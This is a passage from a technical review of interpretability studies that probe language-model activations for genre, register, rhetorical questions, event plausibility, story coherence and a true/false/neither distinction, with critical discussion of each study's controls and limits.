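| Informational | 5,917 |
| Opinion | 4,594 |
| Sports report | 1,975 |
| Personal blog | 1,849 |
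| Persuasion | 950 |
| Discussion | 832 |
| Instructional | 214 |

They ran each piece of text through Mistral, averaged the activations over its tokens at each layer, and trained several standard classifiers on 80 per cent of the data. On the remaining 20 per cent, the best macro F1 was 0.98 for the generated text and 0.71 for CORE. A classifier that always chose the most common class would get about 0.11 and 0.06. The best scores are slightly optimistic because they were selected from many combinations of classifier and layer using the test data.

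Genre detection improved in deeper layers. Averaged activations from the first layers reflect little more than how often each token occurs, so the improvement suggests that Mistral's processing makes the categories easier to distinguish.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lower score on CORE to its larger number of classes and the similarity between them. The small instructional class probably contributes too, because it has only about 43 texts in the test set but counts for an eighth of the macro F1. The generated texts are probably also easier to classify. They all come from one model, and GPT-4 chose their labels by reading the chunks, so a language model can tell the labels from the wording.

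Neither collection separates fiction from fact. In the generated data, "narrative" means an account of connected events, which includes biographies as well as fables. Given a prompt for a tale about a person who builds a machine that predicts the future, Mistral wrote about an inventor called Archimedes in the city of Zephyra. GPT-4 labelled four paragraphs of the tale as narrative and a fifth, which describes the machine's gears and pendulums, as explanatory. It also labelled a paragraph about how a real piece of C++ code works as explanatory. All five paragraphs of the tale are creative text, but a probe that matched these labels perfectly would group the fifth with factual text.

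The merged CORE categories have no class for fiction. A probe that separates news reports from discussions distinguishes two kinds of text that are both mostly about the real world. The study is therefore evidence that register can be read from Mistral's activations, but it does not show whether the model distinguishes factual from creative text. A probe on Piper and Zhou's first-person fiction and memoirs would test this more directly.

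### Random weights and random labels

As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of Mistral whose parameters were all random. The probes on the trained model consistently did better, and they took this as evidence that their probes rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations. The control supports a weaker conclusion, because probes on a trained network can outperform those on a random one by using vocabulary alone.

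Even a network with random weights gives each token its own vector, so the average of these vectors over a text still reflects the text's token frequencies. A probe can perform well above chance using those frequencies alone.

Training also helps a probe by giving words with similar meanings similar vectors. Suppose "whispered" occurs in the narratives used to fit the probe, and "murmured" occurs only in the ones used to test it. In a trained network, a probe that has learned to respond to "whispered" will also respond to "murmured". In a random network the two vectors are unrelated, so the probe has to learn each word separately. Piper and Zhou's classifier gains the same advantage by counting "smiled" and "laughed" together, although its only representation of a text's kind is its 40 frequencies. The trained network's better performance shows that training matters, but information about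 word meanings could be enough to explain it.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report no baseline classifier trained on word counts from the same texts, with the same split into training and test data. They did convert the texts to vectors with a separate, much smaller network and plot the results. The generated texts formed clusters that matched their labels fairly well, while the CORE registers overlapped heavily. This suggests that the generated classes are easy to separate without Mistral, although the plot gives no score to compare with 0.98.

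The team has also been more cautious about the control than it was in the paper's conclusion. It found the gap between the trained and random networks surprisingly small, and suspected that the probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features of the text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that keeps the trained network but randomises the labels. They applied it to part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred, so "harbour" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The network can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and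 Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

The tests used ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. The table compares two of ELMo's layers with an untrained network. It also compares a linear probe with a more flexible probe that has one hidden layer. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
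|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the flexible probe is much better at memorising random ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Restricting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for the real task.

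The untrained network gives almost the same accuracy on parts of speech as ELMo's second layer, 96.3 against 96.6 per cent. But a linear probe is less accurate at memorising random tags from the second layer than from the untrained network, which suggests that individual words are harder to identify in the second layer. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe on the second layer must rely more on properties that ELMo had learned. The untrained network was also a stronger baseline than the random version of Mistral, because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that add context.

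Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights shows whether training makes the category easier to read from the activations. Fitting the probe to random labels shows how much it could achieve by memorising.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's control task for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the words seen in training and guess the most frequent tag for the rest. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Hewitt and Liang measure selectivity by this gap, which made the probe the least selective in the comparison, although another test had indicated that it was the most selective.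 The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a random task can only reflect the probe, since the activations may contain information that helps to solve the task. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check in their 2026 survey.

To make the method work for whole texts, the experimenter has to attach the random labels to something that occurs in both the training and test sets. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and use it in testing. But the texts in the test set are new, so no probe can predict random labels for them better than chance.

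*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful result when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only from position. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must detect something besides position.

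The equivalent for kinds of text would be to give each document a random label and test the probe on new chunks from the same documents. A score above chance would show that the probe can recognise individual documents.

### Unseen documents and unseen novels

This matters for the Mistral study, because chunks of the same generated text could easily have ended up in both the training and the test data. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues say they split the data 80/20, but not whether they kept the chunks of each text together. Their 669 prompts produced 3,914 chunks, or about six per prompt, before they removed those outside the five classes. If they split the chunks at random, almost every test chunk would have had another chunk from the same text in the training data, since the probability that all five others were also in the test set is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent.

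Paragraphs from the tale about Archimedes would share the names and the machine, and four of the five labelled paragraphs are narrative. A probe that recognised the tale and labelled every paragraph "narrative" would be right 80 per cent of the time. This problem should be smaller in CORE, where the labels apply to whole texts, but texts from one website could still share a layout or an author.

Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, assembled ten classification tasks and trained a word-count classifier as a baseline. In their literary genre task, they put all of an author's texts in the same split of the data, so a model can't succeed by recognising an author it saw in training.

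Another task from Bamman and colleagues is to distinguish narrative passages (from biographies, fairy tales and novels) from non-narrative ones (such as scientific abstracts and court proceedings). Because a text's genre completely determines its label, they put each genre in only one part of the data, so a model has to recognise narrative in genres absent from its training data. A study of factual and creative text could do the same, for instance by training a probe on novels and encyclopedias and testing it on fan fiction and news.

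One of the ten datasets, Hippocorpus, comes unusually close to the factual–creative distinction. Online workers wrote first-person stories about real events from the previous six months. Others made up stories on the same topics, and some of the first group retold their own stories two or three months later. The labels record how each story came about, whereas the labels for the other nine tasks come from someone reading the finished text. A probe for the Hippocorpus labels would therefore not simply reproduce a reader's judgement of the wording. Because the real and imagined stories share topics, the probe also could not rely on topic to tell them apart.

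In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) measured how much training on part of a book helps a model identify the genre of other sentences from that book. They took six novels from each of five genres: fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. The models classified single sentences of 20 to 50 words by genre. Hicke and Mimno left one novel per genre out of the training data and used different sentences from the other 25 for training and testing.

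After further training on this task, the two largest models, Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5 XL, were right more than 70 per cent of the time. On the unseen novels their accuracy fell to roughly 50 per cent, about 2.5 times that of random guessing. The word-count baselines also did worse on unseen novels. All these classifiers had therefore learned some features specific to particular books, and the same could be true of the Mistral probes.

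Further training changes a network, so these scores don't show what the models had already learned. Hicke and Mimno therefore asked the models, before this training, to choose each sentence's genre from a list of the five. Llama-3-8B chose correctly for 56.89 per cent of the sentences and Flan-T5 XL for 44.39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

Some of Llama's success may have come from recognising the books. When Hicke and Mimno asked for the author of each sentence, Llama gave the right name 42.06 per cent of the time, and it did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. Flan-T5 XL named the author of only four sentences, or 0.22 per cent, so it probably inferred the genre from the sentence itself. However, its developers had trained it to follow instructions, so its ability to identify genre may not come only from learning to predict text.

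Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences to see which features the further-trained models relied on. Shuffling the words reduced Flan-T5 XL's accuracy to below that of a word-count classifier. The model must therefore have used word order, although some of the drop may be because it had never seen shuffled sentences in training. Removing capitals and punctuation hardly affected genre classification, and masking proper nouns had a small effect on unseen novels. Among the common function words, pronouns mattered most to Flan-T5 XL. In a separate analysis of the model's attention, pronouns made up 11.5 per cent of the most distinctive tokens for the five genres.

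The experiment is thus better evidence than the Mistral study that a model can respond to more than vocabulary. But every sentence in it comes from a novel, so its categories are all types of creative text. *Dracula* and *A Study in Scarlet* differ in subject and plot, but their authors were equally free to invent.

### Probes that agree on the label and disagree on the text

Testing a probe on a different collection is a good way to rule out the peculiarities of one dataset, but even a successful test leaves some doubt about what the probe has found. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) showed this with questions that people ask to make a point rather than to get an answer. Whether a question is rhetorical, like whether a text is fiction, depends on how the writer is using the words. "Who would ever agree with this?" can be a rhetorical question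 or a real request for names.

Yao and colleagues used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, each labeled as rhetorical or informational. They fitted difference-of-means probes and trained linear probes to last-token activations, mainly from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Within one dataset, the trained probes had an AUC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Probes fitted to one dataset and tested on the other still had an AUC of around 0.7 to 0.8, so some of what they detect is common to both datasets.

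Yao and colleagues also compared how different probes ranked the same questions. They listed the 20% of questions that each probe scored as most rhetorical, then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was often below 0.2 when one probe was trained on the dataset the questions came from and the other was trained on the other dataset. With 500 questions and 100 on each list, an overlap of 0.2 means that the lists share about 33 questions. Two random lists would share about 20, for an overlap of 0.11. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

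A simplified example shows how two such different directions can both separate rhetorical from informational questions. Suppose the activations contain two independent features, one for extended argument and one for short, sarcastic retorts. On each feature, rhetorical questions average one unit higher than informational ones, and both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. A probe that uses only the first feature has an AUC of 0.76. A probe with weights of 0.3 on the first feature and 0.95 on the second has an AUC of 0.81. The cosine similarity between the two probes is only 0.3, and they rank different questions as the most rhetorical.

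The Reddit texts that each probe ranked highest are consistent with this. Those at the top of the difference-of-means direction from Reddit were long arguments that use rhetorical questions to move between steps, while those at the top of the direction from Twitter were short, informal questions. The highest-ranked text on the Twitter direction, a paragraph of legal advice that ended with a joke about drinking, ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The second-highest was labelled "informational" and seemed to rank highly only because of the form of its questions. The top 1 per cent of texts averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, so length may account for some of the disagreement.

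Yao and colleagues conclude that the models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues. The low overlap alone does not establish this, because two noisy measurements of a single property can also give the highest scores to different texts. Within a single dataset, the top rankings from the difference-of-means probe and the trained probes overlapped by only about 0.25. The overlap between datasets was only slightly lower, so the examples and the directions are important to the argument.

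Steering gives some evidence that the Twitter direction affects what a model writes. Yao and colleagues added this direction to Qwen3-32B's activations while the model wrote follow-up questions to 400 Twitter posts, and GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (informational) to 10 (rhetorical). The ratings rose with steering strength and reached about 7 at several layers. Yao and colleagues did not report the same test for the Reddit direction, which could have shown whether the two directions produce different kinds of rhetorical question.

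Piper and Zhou's method separated both contemporary fiction and folk tales from non-fiction with an F1 above 0.97. But the classifier trained on contemporary books labelled all the disguised GPT-4 stories as non-fiction, while the one trained on folk tales labelled almost all of them as fiction. A probe for fiction could likewise depend on the kind of fiction in its training data, even if it passes a transfer test.

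## Probable, impossible and nonsensical events

A reader can recognise some fiction from its events alone. If a character cools her wine by holding it over a flame, the text is almost certainly not a news report, however closely its style resembles one. A network that separated possible events from impossible ones would therefore have a cue to fiction that does not depend on register or genre. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this distinction in the activations for single sentences. They used four categories:

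| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | Chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | Chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | Contrary to a law of nature, but conceivable in a world with different laws | Chilling a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | So confused that nobody could say whether it is possible in any world | Chilling a drink using yesterday |

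The inconceivable sentences are nonsensical because they break a verb's requirements for the words around it. For example, "chilling a drink with yesterday" makes no sense because people chill drinks with physical things. Philosophers call categories such as probable, impossible and inconceivable modal, because they concern what could, could not or must be true.

### Building and applying a modal difference vector

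Lepori and colleagues started from a dataset of minimal pairs for every combination of four categories. For example, "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" is impossible, and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" is inconceivable. The dataset's creators estimated that sentences from all four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text, so a model is unlikely to separate the categories by frequency alone.

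To compare probable with impossible events, the researchers ran the two sentences of a pair through a model separately and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the probable sentence's and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a difference-of-means direction, which they call a modal difference vector. The four categories can be paired in six ways, so each model has six such vectors.

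The researchers chose the layer for each vector by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the pairs into five parts, computed the vector at each layer from four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They then picked the layer with the highest accuracy and recomputed the vector there from all the pairs.

To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's activations by the vector and labeled the sentence with the larger result as the probable one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

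Comparing two matched sentences is easier than classifying one sentence on its own. Suppose the scores are 7 for a drink chilled with ice, 4 for one chilled with fire, 3 for a bridge built out of steel and 1 for a bridge built out of soup. Both comparisons are correct, because ice scores higher than fire and steel scores higher than soup. But no single threshold separates ice and steel from fire and soup, because fire scores higher than steel. The subject of the sentence affects the score. Comparing within a pair cancels that effect, but a model processing a novel has no matching sentence to compare with.

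### Other kinds of impossibility

All the impossible events in the original dataset violate physics, and all the inconceivable ones have an abstract thing where a concrete one belongs. Vectors computed from these events might detect only those specific features, so Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors on three other datasets.

One dataset has events that are impossible for other reasons, such as biology ("Someone is about to be born with 2 wings"). The other two have sentences that are inconceivable because a lifeless thing does what only a living one can. In the first of these, the word associations are misleading. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, although microscopes are associated with research, while "funded by the traveler" is improbable. The second contains pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop"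 and "The laptop bought the teacher". A classifier that uses only word counts can't do better than chance on these pairs, so they provide the control for vocabulary that the Mistral study lacked.

The researchers tested eleven models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama-3.2, three of OLMo-2 and two of Gemma-2. The largest has 13 billion parameters. They compared the vectors with three baselines.

- Sentence probability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to a sentence's tokens. This method counts as correct if the sentence from the more plausible category is also the more probable one.
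- Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, which an experimenter can find without labels. Lepori and colleagues computed the first three from Wikipedia text and used cross-validation to pick the most useful component and layer.
- Random vectors went through the same selection, to show how much a lucky direction could achieve.

Sentence probability is the most important of the three, because a model that had learned only to predict text might have no other measure of plausibility. It is also unreliable. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than to a merely unlikely alternative. "Brake" often appears near "car", and this association outweighed the fact that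 a brake can't give out tickets.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the other two baselines. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a news release about the study, reports an accuracy of roughly 85 per cent even for similar categories such as improbable and impossible, but does not specify the dataset.

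The methods differ more clearly on the difficult pairs. Sentence probability did well on reordered words but was systematically wrong when the associations were misleading. Principal components did well on misleading associations but worse on word order. Only the modal difference vectors did well on both, so they contain information about plausibility that sentence probability doesn't capture, which is a stronger result than any in the Mistral study.

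One of the six vectors, the one for impossible versus inconceivable sentences, was not tested this way, because none of the three datasets contains both kinds. The evidence for that distinction comes from the original dataset alone.

### Coarse distinctions come before fine ones

The vectors transferred much better to the other datasets in models with more than about 2 billion parameters than in smaller ones. In the smaller models, sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues infer that these models have no single direction for both nonsense involving abstract things and nonsense involving lifeless agents.

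Size may not fully explain this break. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, so they also had older and much smaller training sets than the rest. The break also concerns transfer, and small models could already make some of the coarser distinctions on the original dataset.

Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The order was the same whether the researchers compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Earlier work, which used the probabilities that models assign to sentences, had found the same order over training but had not found that it depended much on model size.

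Lepori and colleagues suggest that nonsense comes first because it is detectable from the statistics of text. A word like "yesterday" hardly ever appears where a tool would be named. To separate snow (improbable) from fire (impossible), the model needs to know what each does to a drink. Younger children also often struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

A single scale of plausibility could also explain the order of learning, at least for probable, improbable and impossible events. Probable and impossible events would be furthest apart on this scale, so a model with a rough version of it would separate them first. It would need a more precise version to separate improbable events from either. The order of learning therefore doesn't show that the model treats impossibility as a distinct category.

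### Agreement with people, including when they disagree

Experts had labelled every sentence in these tests, but ordinary people do not always agree with such labels or with each other. Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict this disagreement. They projected each sentence onto the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable vectors, then fitted a logistic regression to the three resulting numbers to predict what share of participants would choose each category. They always tested the regression on a sentence left out of the fitting.

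The table shows examples from a dataset in which adults judged whether events were possible. The predictions use activations and probabilities from Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to ... | Participants who answered "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
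| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Sentence probability yields nearly the same prediction for every example. The vectors' predictions follow people's judgements, and the prediction for five days falls between those for the clear cases, as the participants' answers do. Across three datasets, the vectors generally predicted the participants' answers better than the baselines did, and they better predicted which sentences participants would disagree about. Two of the baselines also used three numbers per sentence, so the vectors' advantage doesn't come only from having more numbers to fit.

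This experiment partly answers the worry about pairs, because the regression classifies each sentence alone. But the sentences within a dataset still closely resemble each other, and the researchers fitted a new regression for each dataset. It is still unclear whether one threshold would work for sentences from ordinary books.

Lepori and colleagues also correlated the projections with people's ratings of the sentences. The probable–improbable vector mainly tracked how likely people thought an event was. The impossible–inconceivable vector tracked how easy a sentence was to picture and whether it brought physical objects or places to mind. The researchers propose that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable.

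A simpler possibility is that this vector distinguishes concrete nouns from abstract ones, which would produce the same correlations. In the sentences used to derive it, the impossible events involve things like freezers and fire, while the inconceivable ones involve sighs and yesterdays. Testing the vector on impossible events and on nonsense made only of concrete nouns, like the laptop that buys a teacher, could separate the two explanations.

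### A preliminary steering test

An appendix to the paper describes an attempt to steer two of the smaller successful models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers wrote 30 sentence openings and added a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, to the activations at every position while each model continued the sentences.

Steering changed some completions as intended. Without it, Gemma continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". The vector for impossible events produced "new song", "video game" and "snake", and the one for inconceivable events produced "smile" and "team". Other steered completions were still ordinary. Gemma, steered towards the impossible, named a "laser" as something for measuring furniture, and Llama, steered towards the inconceivable, had people hitting a ball with a bat or a club.

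To measure the overall effect, the researchers computed the probability of each continuation under the unsteered model. As expected, unsteered continuations were the most probable, followed by those steered with the vectors for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. But any strong disturbance can make a model's output less probable, and the only comparison was with no steering. The researchers multiplied every vector by five, so if the vector for inconceivable events is the longest, it would also disturb the model most. Random vectors of matching lengths would have been a useful control. The experiment shows that the vectors affect what the models write, and the examples suggest that they sometimes do so as intended. It does not establish that the models normally use these directions to distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

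### Impossible, or just untypical?

A model could reproduce many of these results by tracking how typical an event is. Fire is a less typical way to chill a drink than snow, and five years is a less typical length of time to stay awake than five days. The tests with misleading associations rule out a measure based on which words tend to occur together, but not one based on how typical the whole event is.

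Stories can separate these, because earlier sentences can make an ordinary event contradictory. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, EACL 2026) uses 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from research on how people read. In one pair, both stories contain the same sentence, in which Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. In the coherent version she has never worried about her diet, and in the incoherent version she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

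A third version adds an explanation to the incoherent story. Mary's friend Joan had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. This "qualified" story makes sense, although the cheeseburger might still surprise a reader.

The researchers fitted linear probes to six models' activations at the end of the critical sentence, and kept the versions of each story together when they divided the data. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

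| Model | Incoherent or coherent | Incoherent or qualified | Coherent or qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The probes were good at separating incoherent stories from coherent ones, but poor at separating incoherent stories from ones that explained a surprising event. Based on this, de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may detect that an event is unexpected without detecting a contradiction.

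The last column makes this reading less secure. If the activations reflected only surprise, and the explanation did nothing to reduce it, the qualified stories should be as easy to separate from the coherent ones as the incoherent stories are, but the probes were near chance on the qualified stories. The explanation may have removed part of the surprise, which would leave these stories in the middle and hard to separate from either side. Explanations of this sort only partly remove the difficulty for human readers too. Or there may have been too few stories, as scores well below 0.5 at the best layer would suggest.

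Other results in the study fit the typicality interpretation better. The event conflicts with the setting in ten of the stories, as when tourists in a desert get caught in the rain, and with a character's established traits in the other fifteen, as with Mary. The probes were generally more accurate on conflicts with the setting, where general knowledge, for example of deserts, is enough to detect the conflict. Human readers spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both kinds of story (1.97 and 1.91 seconds on average), though the human experiment was not designed for this comparison.

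Probe accuracy also fell, from between 0.80 and 0.96 at the critical sentence to between 0.60 and 0.82 at the end of the story. When asked to rate the coherence of each story from 1 to 7, four of the six models rated the coherent versions less than one point higher on average than the incoherent ones. So even where a probe could detect the incoherence from a model's activations, the model's ratings reflected it only weakly.

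*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small study of philosophical puzzles, suggests something similar. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, including contradictions ("The object is entirely red and not red at the same time"), paradoxes and coherent statements on the same subjects. A linear probe separated the coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), while classifiers based on words or letter sequences stayed near 0.5. But when the model had to name the problem, it called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Lee concludes that the model more readily represents that something is wrong with a statement than what is wrong with it.

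Lepori and colleagues found some evidence against a single scale of typicality. Removing any one of the three vectors made their regression significantly worse at predicting how people sorted sentences into the four categories. But the vector that separates improbable from impossible sentences, which matters most here, was the hardest to interpret. It correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, whether a sentence made sense and even grammaticality.

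A better test would use events that are typical but impossible, such as a witch flying on a broomstick in a fairy tale, and events that are possible but almost never written about, such as a person being struck by two meteorites on the same day. A model that tracks what usually happens in text might rank the witch as more plausible than the meteorite strikes, while one that represents physical possibility should rank her as less plausible. The result matters particularly for fiction, because most familiar impossible events come from stories.

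### From events to texts

Even a perfect detector of impossible events would not separate factual from creative text, because every event in a realistic novel could have happened. An encyclopedia and a novel can both describe a harbour freezing over, for example.

Factual texts often describe improbable, impossible or nonsensical events. Newspaper editors prefer unusual events to ordinary ones. An encyclopedia article on Greek myth recounts how Athena sprang from the head of Zeus, and a linguistics textbook may print nonsensical sentences as examples. These texts are all factual because their authors are reporting on the news, the myth or the language.

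An impossible event can still be strong evidence that a passage is fiction, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it is factual. Suppose that 30 per cent of fiction passages and 1 per cent of factual passages contain an impossible event, and the two kinds of passage are equally common. Finding such an event then raises the probability of fiction from 0.5 to 0.97, while finding none lowers it only to 0.41. This cue could help a network a lot in recognising fantasy, but hardly at all in recognising realistic fiction.

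Lepori and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models represent the difference between "real life and mere fantasy". This is reasonable if "fantasy" means events that could not happen, but not if it means text whose author is free to invent. Their test sentences also have no surrounding story. In a story about a wizard whose fire is cold, chilling a drink with fire is ordinary, so a model that follows the story has to treat the event as normal there while still treating it as impossible in a real kitchen.

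## Statements about fictional worlds beside true and false ones

Bikini Bottom is the home town of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. The sentence "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is true if it is about the cartoon, but false if it is about the real Pacific, which has no such town. A probe with only two labels, true and false, must assign one of them to this sentence, regardless of what the model has learned about it.

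### A third label

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built a probe with a third label, "neither". They define a statement as true if its probability, given what the model has learned, is above a threshold, false if its negation's probability is above a threshold, and neither if both fall short. With thresholds of 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.9 would count as true. A statement would count as neither if it and its negation each had a probability of 0.5.

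Nobody can look these probabilities up, and researchers rarely know exactly what a model's training data contained. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore used names that no model could have learned about. They generated the names with a program, based on the letter patterns of real ones, and removed any that existed in the world or in fiction. One of the resulting sentences is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They combined such sentences with true and false ones about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and included negated versions of every kind.

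This definition works poorly for fiction. Nearly all texts that locate Bikini Bottom put it in the Pacific, so a model could have strong support for that claim, which would make it "true". People who call the claim neither true nor false usually do so because the town does not exist, not because of how much support the claim has. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left fiction out, so they did not have to choose between the two readings.

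### What earlier probes took for granted

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to three assumptions in earlier work, including work by Marks and Tegmark. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. A probe built on this assumption must label a statement false if it doesn't label it true, even when the model has no information either way.

They also doubt that true and false labels taken from an atlas match what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for rejecting it. A probe's score isn't enough to show whether a label matches what the model has learned, because the score is a distance from the probe's decision boundary, not a probability. A middling score could mean the model is uncertain or the probe is poor.

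The remaining assumption is that a model's classification of a statement can be detected at the end of the sentence. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" cannot be classified before the word "Latvia", and a model does not have to retain its classification until the full stop.

The paper's own probe, sAwMIL, searches for the informative tokens. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of items rather than individual items. Here each bag is a sentence, and its items are the activations at its tokens. To find the signal for "true", the method first fits a linear classifier, assuming that each true sentence contains at least one token with the signal and that no other sentence contains any. It then marks the highest-scoring tokens in the true sentences as positive, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Finally, it discards the sentence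 boundaries and fits an ordinary linear classifier to the marked tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeated this for "false" and "neither", then converted the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples held back from training to turn the output into a set of plausible labels. The experimenter can require the set to contain the correct label at least, say, 90 per cent of the time for statements like the held-back ones. An unclear statement may get two labels, and a very unusual one may get none.

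### Whether "neither" is a signal of its own

Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained on true, false and "neither" statements did much better than probes trained only on true and false ones. The two-class probes could label a statement "neither" only when conformal prediction did not produce a single label, and they often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false. An ordinary three-class classifier at the last token did about as well as sAwMIL, so much of the gain came from training on the third label. The search over tokens helped more when the probe classified whole sentences or was applied to another domain.

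Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third kind of signal, separate from true and false. Their results support the narrower claim that a linear probe can read the third class, "neither", from the activations. The probe may only be detecting unknown names. Such a detector would transfer well from cities to medicines, since every "neither" statement in both domains contains invented names. They acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural cases of missing knowledge.

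They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites, partly because the directions for "true" and "false" were not exactly opposite. This evidence is weak, because probe directions can differ in this way even when truth and falsehood are perfect opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are opposites on the first coordinate. The widest-margin linear probe for true statements against all others has the score x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for the rest. The corresponding probe for false statements has the score −x₁ − x₂. The two directions, (1, −1) and (−1, −1), are perpendicular because each probe must also separate its category from the invented statements.

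Steering provides stronger evidence, but only for one of the three signals. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activations just before the end of a statement and measured the difference between the effect on the correct ending and the effect on a random ending of the same length. At the largest shift, the "true" direction from sAwMIL had a standardised effect of 0.44 on this difference, compared with 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction. They did not test the "neither" direction this way, so we don't know whether the models use it.

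### Counting fiction as true

In a follow-up experiment, researchers added fictional statements to the same three datasets. The places came from books, films, television and games, and include Quahog, Rhode Island, the setting of the cartoon *Family Guy*. The medicines came from lists of imaginary drugs and diseases, and the words came from Roald Dahl's Gobblefunk and two languages invented for the screen, Dothraki and Na'vi. The researchers labeled the fictional statements "neither" because their subjects do not exist, whereas the synthetic statements, such as the one about Staakess, have that label because no model has any information about them.

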